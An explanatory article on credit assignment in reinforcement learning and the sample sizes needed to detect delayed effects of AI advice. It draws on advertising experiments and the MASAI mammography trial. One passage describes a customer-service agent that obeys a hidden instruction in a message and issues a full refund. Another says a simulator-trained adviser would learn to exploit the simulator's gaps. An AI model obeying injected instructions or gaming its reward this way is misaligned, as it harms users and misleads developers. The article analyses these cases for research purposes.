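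It also would not help the owner of a shop that closed after bad advice. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, or the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. The failure of a business is not covered, although national law may offer other routes.

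The directive also sets deadlines for harms that take years to appear. A claimant has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

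## How reinforcement learning assigns credit in tasks that can be repeated

Nobody can rerun what happened to the bakery without the advice. Most research on reinforcement learning uses games and simulated tasks, where a program can face the same choice thousands of times. Researchers have studied how to assign credit under these easier conditions for more than sixty years, and a developer who wanted to train the adviser on business survival would start from their methods.

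In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the problem facing a program that wins a game: it learns only that it won, and has to divide the credit among the many decisions it made. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the temporal credit assignment problem and name three things that make it hard. The effect of an action may appear only much later. Different sequences of actions may lead to the same result (chess players call this a transposition), so a win that followed one sequence does not show that choosing it mattered. And many actions hardly influence the outcome, yet they appear in the record of every win.

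### Rewards, discounts and learned values

The simplest method, REINFORCE, credits every action in an episode with the final reward. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, which is the action's propensity. After each episode, the training process changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where R is the reward, the sum runs over the steps t of the episode, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action at step t more likely. An irrelevant action gets as much credit as the decisive one. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, because irrelevant actions turn up about as often in good episodes as in bad ones, but that can take a very large number of episodes.

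*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a small example in which REINFORCE credits an action for a lucky reward. An agent's first action takes it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines the reward, which is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If the agent takes the luck branch and gets 1, REINFORCE credits its last action with 1, the same credit it gives the right choice on the skill branch.

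One common adjustment is discounting, which multiplies the reward R by a factor γ for every step between the action and the reward, so an action k steps before the reward gets γᵏR. At γ = 0.99, an action 100 steps back gets 37% of the reward and one 500 steps back gets 0.66%. Discounting assumes that recent actions matter most. For the shop that dropped its supplier, this assumption would wrongly put most of the blame on whatever the adviser said just before the shop closed, perhaps about how to end the lease. A discount factor much closer to 1 would avoid that, but it would again credit all the actions almost equally.

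Learned value estimates assign credit more selectively. V(s) is the average reward that follows situation s under the current policy, and Q(s,a) is the average if the policy takes action a there. The action's credit is its advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). On the luck branch, V and Q are both 0.5 whatever the last action is, so that action's advantage is zero. On the skill branch, an agent that chooses at random has V = 0.5, and the right choice has Q = 1, so it gets +0.5. The first action gets no credit yet, because both branches have a value of 0.5. Once the agent reliably makes the right last choice, the skill branch has a value of 1. If the agent still picks branches at random, V at the start is 0.75, so the earlier decision to take the skill branch now gets +0.25.

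Nobody knows V in advance, so developers train a second model, the critic, to predict it. The critic makes it possible to credit an action before the outcome arrives, using the change in the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is any reward received at step t. Ignoring the discount, if a message moved a firm from a situation with a 60% predicted chance of survival to one with 65%, the message would get 5 points immediately. The critic can only do this if it has already learned from finished episodes how firms in each situation fare. When the only reward comes at the end, the simplest version of the method passes credit back one step per episode, so the first of 100 actions gets none until roughly 100 episodes have finished.

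### Credit in hindsight

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced hindsight credit assignment, which works backwards from the outcome. It compares h(a|s, outcome), the probability that the policy took action a given how things turned out, with π(a|s), the probability beforehand. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into an effect:

P(outcome | s, a) = P(outcome | s) × h(a|s, outcome) / π(a|s).

The invented adviser's records show how this works. The adviser sent the cost-cutting advice to 400 of 500 struggling firms, so before the outcomes were known, the probability that a firm had received it was 80%. Of the 320 firms that survived, 260 (81.25%) had received it. Dividing 81.25% by 80% gives 1.0156, and multiplying that by the overall survival rate of 64% gives 65%, the survival rate with the advice. The same calculation for firms that did not get the advice (18.75% against 20%) gives a survival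 rate of 60%. The difference of 5 points is the true effect of the advice.

If s leaves out whether the firm was struggling, the calculation gives the same false 13-point harm as before. Hindsight credit uses only what is in the records, so it doesn't remove confounding. This is usually harmless in a simulated game, because the algorithm chooses the actions itself and often has access to everything the choice depended on.

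Working backwards lets the ratio link an early action directly to a late reward, skipping the steps between them. It also gives an estimate for every available action, including those the policy did not take.

The original version compared actions with later situations, which could make the method useless because a later situation often reveals which action came before it. An adviser's chat log, for example, contains the message the adviser sent. In that case h is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all the others, and the method reduces to REINFORCE. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues proposed COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), which uses later rewards instead of later situations because rewards carry much less irrelevant information about past actions.

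But COCOA still treats the reward that comes immediately after an action in the REINFORCE way. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, showed that this is costly when rewards are noisy. In one of their tests, only the first of 50 actions matters. It decides whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02, and at every other step the agent gets −0.08 or +0.12 at random. Over an episode, the random part typically varies by about 0.7, some 35 times the size of the reward that matters. COCOA learned slowly here even when the researchers gave it perfect hindsight probabilities. Their correction, R-HCA, applies the ratio to immediate rewards as well:

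Q(sₜ, a) = average of Σₖ γᵏ × [h(a|sₜ, Rₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|sₜ)] × Rₜ₊ₖ, starting from k = 0,

where COCOA applies the ratio only from k = 1. In a one-step test with two actions and very noisy rewards, this cut the variance of the estimates from 5.99 to 0.11.

These gains depend on the task. In a game where a player moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, the researchers froze the paddle after four moves, about 35 steps before the result, and added random rewards along the way. Standard training with a critic failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. With less noise, standard training was the strongest method in nearly every version of the game. It was also far ahead on Lunar Lander, where feedback comes quickly and depends on several things at once. The hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy and go out of date as training changes it, so developers usually estimate them from only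 the most recent episodes.

### Separating skill from luck

An advantage is an average over everything that chance might do after the action. Li and colleagues instead ask how much an action contributed in one particular episode. Their method takes a finished episode with outcome Y, picks a set Z of its actions, and replaces those with fresh draws from the policy. Wherever the situation and the action still match the original, it keeps the chance events as they were, and where they differ it draws new ones. If the resulting outcome is Y_Z, the contribution of the set is f(Z) = Y − Y_Z. The credit for the action at step t is its Shapley value, with the actions as the causes:

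φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)],

where T is the number of steps and the sum runs over all sets that leave out step t. In the lucky episode, the last action had no effect on the reward, so its credit is zero.

This comes close to computing an individual effect. It is possible in a simulator because the program controls the random numbers and can give two runs the same luck. Once the runs diverge, however, deciding which events count as "the same luck" is a modelling choice. Li and colleagues make it by assuming that chance events in different situations are independent.

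Keeping the luck fixed also speeds up learning when rewards are noisy, because much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. On a 100-step version of the two-branch task, with noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, the method did better than all the others tested. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better. The extra simulation takes a lot of computation. On another task, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, the researchers ran 16 simulated variations per real episode. The method needed far fewer episodes than the others, but not less simulation overall.

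The credit also depends on what replaces the original actions, in line with Holland's point that an effect is always relative to an alternative. Li and colleagues tested this on a small puzzle where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When they compared the agent's actions with random ones, credit spread almost evenly over all the steps. When they compared them with a policy that could already navigate, the steps after the door got almost none.

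### Language-model agents and counterfactual replay

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, 56 of which propose a new way to assign credit. The standard approach still gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same credit. This works tolerably for short answers, but an agent that browses the web or edits software may take more than 100 turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens. If the episode fails, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

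The survey also proves that a log of what an agent read, did and achieved may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden fact, true half the time, determines whether an agent acts, and every recorded run succeeds. Two opposite cases would produce this same log. In the first, the agents that acted would have failed otherwise, and those that held back would have succeeded either way, so acting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. In the second, the agents that held back would have failed if they had acted, and the rest would have succeeded either way, so acting lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points on average.

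Counterfactual replay gets around this by going back to a saved state and trying the step again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives a procedure:

1. Choose a step in the recorded run and keep every action before it.
2. Let the same model choose again at that step.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making all its later choices afresh.
4. Repeat this many times, count the bad outcomes, and compare their frequency with the outcome of the original run.

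In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Someone reading the log might blame the step that issued the refund, but sampling that step again would change little, because the agent had already decided.

Because of step 3, redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws the decisive later one, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. For failures that need two mistakes together, the procedure divides the blame by Shapley values. In a test with a known answer, it gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and about zero to the one that did not. Shah has tested the method only on artificial models of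 this kind, and it does not cover tools with real side effects, such as issuing a refund, which restoring a file cannot undo.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. This shows that a fix was available, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in the chance of success. Replay can also guide training. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts a model partway through its reasoning and compares the continuations. In one version, the model finds its own first mistake and restarts there. To save money, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) predicts the credit of every decision, replays only some of them, and uses the results to correct the predictions.

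Restoring a state exactly is difficult. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that giving a model the same text again does not put it back in exactly the same state, because small rounding differences depend on how the computer groups its work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a different problem in a test environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored copies that matched the originals by every check they had. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched. The final score did not change in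 any of the cases, so a developer who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem.

Developers can measure the delayed harm of a coding agent's earlier edits because they can restore a clean copy of the code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

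### An audit of cheaper credit signals

Replaying every step takes a lot of compute, so many training methods use signals that need less. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) checked several of these signals against replay, using small open models that did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Zhang replayed individual turns with the original action and with alternatives, ran each version to the end, and treated the difference in success rates as the true effect of the action.

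One of the signals, implicit credit, comes from a hindsight method for language-model agents and uses the model's own probabilities. It mostly followed how likely the model had been to take the action (a median rank correlation of 0.75 over 47 runs). After Zhang controlled for that likelihood, implicit credit had a correlation of −0.004 with the replayed effect over 1,768 turns, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one run the agent kept trying to take a cloth from the toilet after the simulation had reported that nothing happened. The signal's confidence in these repetitions was above 0.9999, although the replayed effects at three of the turns were +0.33, −0.17 and +0.25.

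The model's uncertainty was about as good as random selection at identifying important steps. A rule that sent the least confident 13.1% of turns to a second model for checking caught 11.9% of the turns that replay had identified as pivotal.

Zhang then trained the model in seven ways, including on the final outcome alone, on implicit credit and on a language-model judge's scores. The untrained model solved 54 of 128 new tasks, and no trained version reliably beat it. But the test could detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more, so the choice of credit signal may still matter.

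The October revision makes weaker claims, partly because replay is itself noisy. It reports two independent sets of replays, with 27,520 continuations of 172 turns. The two sets' effect estimates correlated at 0.74, but their rankings of the turns correlated at only 0.33. With 16 continuations for each option, chance alone typically shifts a difference in success rates by up to 18 points. The revision also tests whether 30 failed runs could be rescued by switching to a better action at the steps the signals had picked out. This raised success by 8.5 points compared with rerunning the original action from the same steps. Switching at random steps did nearly as well, and the signals' 3.3-point advantage could easily be chance. These results are a good reason to test a credit signal before relying on it, but they come from one simulated environment and don't show that such signals fail everywhere.

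### When the outcome is two years away

These methods assume that a situation comes up many times and that the outcome arrives within the episode. Replay also requires an environment that somebody can reset or simulate.

An adviser with 100,000 client firms gets many episodes in parallel, but each set of outcomes takes two years to arrive. Hindsight probabilities describe the policy that produced the data, which the developer will probably have replaced several times by then.

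If an episode is a ten-minute conversation, the outcome arrives after the episode ends. The developer could extend the episode to two years, but it would then include the rent increase, the new competitor and everything the owner decided for herself. With one step a day and a discount factor of 0.99, advice given on the first day would get less than 0.1% of the credit for the final outcome.

Resetting doesn't work here because the developer can't restore the bakery, its landlord or its customers. She can only restore the adviser's side of the conversation and see what else the model might have written to the bakery. But she can randomly choose which message to send to each of many firms.

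A simulator could run two years of business in a minute. The developer could run the same bakery with and without the advice, with the same customers and the same rent increase, and measure the advice's effect on that bakery. But this would be the effect in the simulator, which could differ from the effect in reality. Suppose the simulator's builders assume that laying off the only salesperson lowers survival by 10 points when the real figure is 25. With the invented adviser's other numbers unchanged, the simulator would credit the cost-cutting advice with raising survival by 5 points, while in real firms the advice would lower it by one point. An adviser trained there would learn to give advice that makes real firms more likely to close. It would also learn to exploit whatever the builders left out, for example by recommending pay cuts if simulated employees never resign.

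Chenchen Zhang's survey treats results from a simulated world as proxies unless someone has checked them against real interventions or continuations. To check the lay-off figure, the developer would need to know how firms that lost their salesperson fared two years later, compared with similar firms that kept theirs.

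## How many outcomes it takes to see one action's effect

Comparing firms after two years works only if there are enough of them, because luck strongly affects which firms survive. Suppose the developer randomly picks 100 of 200 firms to get the cost-cutting advice, which raises survival from 75% to 80%. On average, 80 advised firms and 75 of the others will survive. But each count typically varies by about four firms in either direction, so the advised group will have fewer survivors roughly one time in five even though the advice works.

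She can calculate in advance how many firms she needs. With n firms in each group, and survival rates of p₁ with the advice and p₀ without it, the difference between the groups has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n].

She also has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, she reports an effect only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the advice does nothing. At 80% power, she has an 80% chance of reporting an effect of the size she is looking for, if it exists. For that, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives the formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*:

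n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. For survival rates of 80% and 75%, n is about 1,100, so she needs 2,200 firms in total. If the advice raises survival only to 75.5%, she needs about 117,000 firms in each group.

The number of outcomes needed also depends on the starting rate. In a worked example from *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, 5% of patients need a second operation after one treatment for ankle fractures, and 10% do after another. The difference is again 5 percentage points, but 433 patients per group are enough, because rare or nearly certain outcomes vary less from person to person.

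### One message among many

A business adviser sends a client many messages, and any effect on survival is probably spread over them. If K messages share a 5-point effect equally, each has 1/K of the effect, and because the formula divides by the square of the effect, each needs about K² times as many firms:

| Messages sharing the 5 points | Effect of each | Firms per group to detect one |
|---|---|---|
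| 1 | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 4,500 |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 117,000 |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 11.8 million |

If the developer randomizes all ten messages independently, she can use the same 234,000 firms to estimate the effect of each one.

Running a smaller trial can mislead her. With 1,100 firms per group and a true effect of half a point, the standard error is 1.8 points, so she reports a difference only if it reaches 3.6 points. Any benefit she reports will therefore be at least seven times too large. She will report a difference in only about 6% of such trials, and in more than a fifth of those she will conclude that a helpful message does harm. A developer who tested many messages this way and trained on the "significant" ones would be training mostly on chance differences.

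### Noise that adds up

Waiting longer to measure the outcome can multiply the required sample again. Suppose a message brings in one extra order worth $500 in profit, and firms' monthly profits have a standard deviation of $5,000. If each month's variation is independent of the others, detecting the $500 in the first month's profits takes about 1,570 firms per group. If the developer instead compares total profits over 24 months, the effect is still $500 but the variance is 24 times as large, so she needs about 37,700 firms per group. In general, a fixed early effect measured over T periods of independent noise needs T times the sample. If ten messages share the $500 equally, detecting one message's $50 share takes 100 times the sample, and doing so over 24 months takes 24 × 100 = 2,400 times the sample.

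The problem is worse with real profits, because a firm that does badly one month tends to do badly the next, so the noise grows faster than T. But a message that added $500 every month would become easier to detect over time. After 24 months, 65 firms per group would be enough.

Survival is a single yes-or-no result rather than a sum, so its variance, p(1 − p), never exceeds 0.25, however long the developer waits. Late survival is still hard to use because the effect may fade. If half the firms that the advice saved closed in the third year anyway, the 5-point effect would shrink to 2.5 points and she would need roughly four times as many firms.

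### What 25 advertising experiments could detect

Advertisers have run into these limits with far more data than most AI developers have on their users' long-term outcomes. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, which together had spent $2.8 million on the advertising. Most of the campaigns reached millions of customers. The researchers wanted to know the return on investment, which is profit as a percentage of what the ads cost. A return of −100% means the ads sold nothing extra, and 0% means they just paid for themselves.

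The median confidence interval was over 100 percentage points wide. For a campaign with a measured return of 0%, an interval that wide would include both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

The ads were randomized, so the difficulty came from how much sales varied between customers, not from confounding. The standard deviation of individual sales was often ten times the mean, because in any two weeks most people buy nothing from a given shop and a few spend a lot. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. Customers spend $7 on average over the two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. With a 50% profit margin, the ads have to add 35 cents of sales per person, or 5%, to earn a 25% return.

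Detecting a 35-cent effect against $75 of noise takes about 720,000 people per group by the formula above. That would only show that the ads had some effect. A campaign that just paid for itself would add 28 cents, so telling a 25% return from a 0% return requires detecting a 7-cent difference, which takes about 18 million people per group.

Lewis and Rao checked what each of the 25 experiments could have detected:

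- If the campaign had exactly paid for itself, only 10 of the 25 experiments could have reliably shown that the ads had any effect.
- Only three could have reliably distinguished a 50% return from breaking even. The median campaign would have had to be nine times larger.
- None could have reliably distinguished a 10% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median one for financial firms 1,241 times larger.

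They concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person tracked for one week.

The invented adviser's effect is easier to detect than the ad's. Five percentage points of survival is about 0.12 standard deviations, while the ad's 35 cents is 0.0047. Even the message's half-point effect is about two and a half times as large as the ad's, relative to noise. But an advertiser can collect a million outcomes in two weeks, and few business advisers will ever have a million client firms.

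The same problem affects medical outcomes that take years to appear. Lewis and Rao cite a vitamin E trial that followed 39,876 healthy women for at least a decade. The result was compatible with anything from a 23% reduction in heart attack risk to an 18% increase.

### Why advertisers stop measuring after a few weeks

An ad may keep influencing people after the campaign ends, so one might expect a longer study to give a better estimate. Lewis and Rao show why it often does not. Let Δₜ be the effect in week t. The precision of the estimated total after T weeks depends on

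(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / √T,

because the effects add up while the noise grows with the square root of time. Another week improves the precision only if its effect is more than about half the average effect of the weeks before it. In their example, an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, so by this rule a third week would have to add at least 1.75%. In fact the second week already fails the test, because 2% is less than half of 5%.

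An ad's effect has to fade eventually, since otherwise one campaign would sell an infinite amount. In the Yahoo! experiments, Lewis and colleagues found that the estimated total effect tended to grow as they extended the measurement window, but the uncertainty grew faster. They call estimating the long-run effect "a losing proposition". To choose the best time to stop measuring, an analyst has to know how quickly the effect fades, which is part of what she is trying to find out. Lewis and colleagues stopped after one to four weeks, which they describe as a judgment call.

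This result concerns only precision. A four-week window gives a more precise estimate of the four-week effect, which may differ from the effect the advertiser cares about. An ad that only persuades people to buy in May what they would have bought in June appears to raise sales after four weeks but not after eight.

### How much one result can teach a model

The same scarcity appears in training as a shortage of information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated its size in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model learning to predict the next token of existing text gets information from every token, perhaps 3 bits each for most of training. With reinforcement learning on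 a pass-or-fail task, it gets at most one bit per attempt, and less if it usually passes or usually fails.

Ord took the length of an attempt from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem. An attempt of that length yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. An agent that uses a million tokens on a software task yields less than one bit per million tokens.

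Ord warns that these are upper limits, and that a model may not learn all the information it gets. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always relevant, unlike much internet text. And reinforcement learning has clearly worked, for example on olympiad mathematics. He guesses that scarce information limits the breadth of a model's improvement more than its skill at the tasks it trains on.

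By Ord's measure, a firm's survival looks almost as informative as a mathematics result. With survival rates of 75% and 80% and half the firms advised, learning whether one firm survived provides 0.77 bits. Yet most of that information is about the rent, the competitor and everything else that happened to the firm. To find out how much of it concerns the advice, we can calculate how much less uncertain survival becomes once we know whether the firm got the advice:

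I = H((p₁ + p₀)/2) − ½[H(p₁) + H(p₀)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For the invented adviser, learning whether a firm survived gives us 0.7692 − ½(0.7219 + 0.8113), or about 0.0026 bits, of information about the advice. That is only about a third of one percent of the 0.7692 bits we learn from the firm's outcome. If the advice raises the survival rate by only half a percentage point, the figure is 0.000024 bits.

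These numbers are consistent with the sample sizes. The 2,200 firms in the first trial provide about 5.7 bits in total, as do the 234,000 firms in the second. Detecting an effect at 5% significance and 80% power takes that much information whatever the effect's size. When the effect is smaller, each firm provides less information, so a trial needs more firms.

A mathematics problem is much better suited to training. Whether the answer is right depends almost entirely on what the model wrote, so the one bit of feedback reflects the model's own actions, even if it does not show which action mattered. If one bit is not enough, the developer can generate another 10,000 tokens within minutes, whereas the outcome for another firm takes two years.

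### Learning without certainty

Training can improve a model without establishing whether each action helped, because it makes many small adjustments that only need to be right slightly more often than wrong. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that although the reward carries little information, training can separate that information cleanly from the noise, because only what helped the model succeed is correlated with the reward.

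This is a good reply, and an example shows how much such a trial can gain. Suppose the adviser has 20 places in its conversations where it can choose between two versions of a message, and at each place one version raises survival by half a percentage point more than the other. If the effects simply add up, survival is 75% when it always picks the worse version and 85% when it always picks the better one. The developer randomizes all 20 choices in the same 2,200 firms and then, for each choice, keeps the version that did better. The trial is far too small to establish any single difference, but she will keep the better version in about 12 of the 20 cases, and survival will be about 81%, compared with 80% from choosing at random. She would have improved the adviser without knowing which choices were right. To confirm the improvement, she would need more than 18,000 firms per group and another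 two years.

The developer gets this result only because she randomized the messages. In ordinary records, the separation that *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* describes does not hold. Cost-cutting advice is correlated with closure because it goes to struggling firms, so a million more records would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

Pooling also assumes that the cases are alike. Lewis and Rao thought that some firms could learn the average return on all their ads from repeated $500,000 advertising experiments. But a single campaign's result would still be too noisy to change anyone's estimate of that campaign much. Similarly, a developer who pooled every message labelled "cut costs" would learn only the average effect of those messages.

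### When effects are large

Large effects can be detected with few cases. If a message raised survival from 75% to 95%, about 50 firms per group would be enough to detect it, and if it lowered survival to 55%, about 90 would be enough. But few messages can help this much. When 75% of firms survive without the adviser, all its messages together can add at most 25 points, so at most five could add 5 points each. Lewis and Rao make a similar argument about ads, which are so cheap that a campaign can pay for itself by changing the behaviour of very few people. The possible harm is larger, because survival can fall by 75 points, and a single bad message, such as one that tells owners to stop paying a tax, could cause much of that drop. Late outcomes are therefore better for detecting a disastrous type of advice than for ranking several decent ones.

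A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few firms. If the half point came entirely from a tenth of firms, whose survival rose from 75% to 80%, a trial on those firms alone would need about 1,100 per group instead of 117,000, but the developer would have to know beforehand which firms they were. If she checked 20 kinds of firm after the trial, she should expect about one to show a "significant" effect by chance. Lewis and Rao found the same trade-off in targeting. Testing only the most responsive customers helps if the effect is concentrated in them, but hurts if it is spread evenly, because the trial then has fewer people and no larger effect to detect.

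### Predicting away the noise

Good predictions can remove some of the noise. If the developer knows which firms were struggling at the start, she can compare firms of the same kind, as she did with the records. A firm's starting condition explains 12% of the variation in survival among firms without the advice. Adjusting for it reduces the sample needed to detect the 5-point effect from about 1,100 to 950 per group, and the sample needed to detect the half-point effect from 117,000 to 103,000.

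Better predictors would reduce the required sample further, but only by a limited amount. Lewis and Rao found that customers' past purchases were the best predictor of their later ones and reduced the variance by up to 40%. A predictor that explained half the variance would reduce the standard error by only 29%, the same as doubling the sample. To make the half-point effect as easy to detect as the 5-point effect, the developer would have to reduce the standard error tenfold, which means predicting 99% of the variation in which firms survive. Nobody can forecast small businesses that well, and past survival can't serve as a predictor the way past purchases do, because every firm that asks for advice has survived so far.

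She can also use events from after the advice if the advice did not influence them. A landlord's rent increase in month eight would usually qualify, but a cash shortage in month six would not, because the advice itself makes shortages less common. An earlier measurement, such as sales after three months, would be less noisy than survival after two years, but it would be a different outcome.

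## Randomizing who gets the AI system

Tossing a coin to decide which firms get the adviser would correct for the adviser having picked mostly struggling firms. Collecting more records would not. With a coin toss, about half the firms in each group will be struggling, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones, or even that struggling affects the outcome. Owners who have privately heard that their biggest customer is leaving will also be about equally common in both groups, because a coin toss can't depend on what an owner has heard.

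The groups will still differ a little by chance. With 1,100 firms in each, the share of struggling firms typically differs by about 2 percentage points, which shifts the comparison of survival rates by about 0.6 points. The standard error of 1.8 points allows for this and every other chance difference, including those nobody has thought of.

The developer learns the average effect of giving firms this version of the adviser, compared with whatever the other firms had. That average includes owners who ignored the adviser and owners who misunderstood it. She can't isolate the effect of any single message, because the advised firms got all of the adviser's messages and the others got none. To do that, she would have to randomize within the conversations. Randomization also does not establish what Mukundan and colleagues call external validity, which is whether evidence from the trial extends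 to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which the system will be used.

### AI support in Swedish breast screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women to this standard method or to one that used AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the late outcome.

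The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each of the mammograms with the highest scores, and only one read each of the others. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The danger was that a single reader might miss more cancers.

A missed cancer often appears later as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, the researchers randomized 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support, and excluded only 19 from the analysis. The rate of interval cancer was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support, 12% lower than the 1.76 per 1,000 without it.

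That is 82 women against 93. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the groups at 53,043 and 52,872 women. The difference between two counts of this size typically varies by about 13 through chance alone (the square root of 82 + 93), so a gap of 11 is unremarkable. Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the two rates, so the effect of the AI-supported method could be anywhere from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. If the true reduction is 12%, detecting it reliably would take roughly 590,000 women per group, about eleven times as many as took part.

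The researchers had designed the trial to answer an easier question, whether the AI-supported method was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The upper end of the interval was 18%, so the method passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 20%.

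Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group in the trial did have fewer, but that is weak evidence about the next 100,000 women. In Hall (2026), *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the researchers say that the study "was not powered to show superiority". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

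The groups differed more clearly in the share of cancers caught at screening, out of all that appeared either at screening or in the interval. This share was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. That is about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

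The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial program. The Lancet published the interval cancer result at the end of January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

The effect measured in the MASAI trial comes from the AI program's scores and marks together with radiologists who knew how to use them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The effect also depends on what AI support replaces, which is different in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages MASAI with a Korean study and a third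 study, but advises readers not to use the average because the studies addressed different questions.

### AI job interviewers

Systems built on language models have had less time to produce late outcomes. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, of an AI that interviews job applicants by telephone. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, used it to fill customer service jobs in the Philippines. From 7 March to 7 June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible and randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters, who made every hiring decision.

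| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about 8 more people being in the job a month after starting. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance. Jabarian and Henkel describe the last row as 17% higher retention, but people hired through the AI don't seem to stay longer. Of those who started, 82% were still there after a month in both groups, so the gain comes from more people starting.

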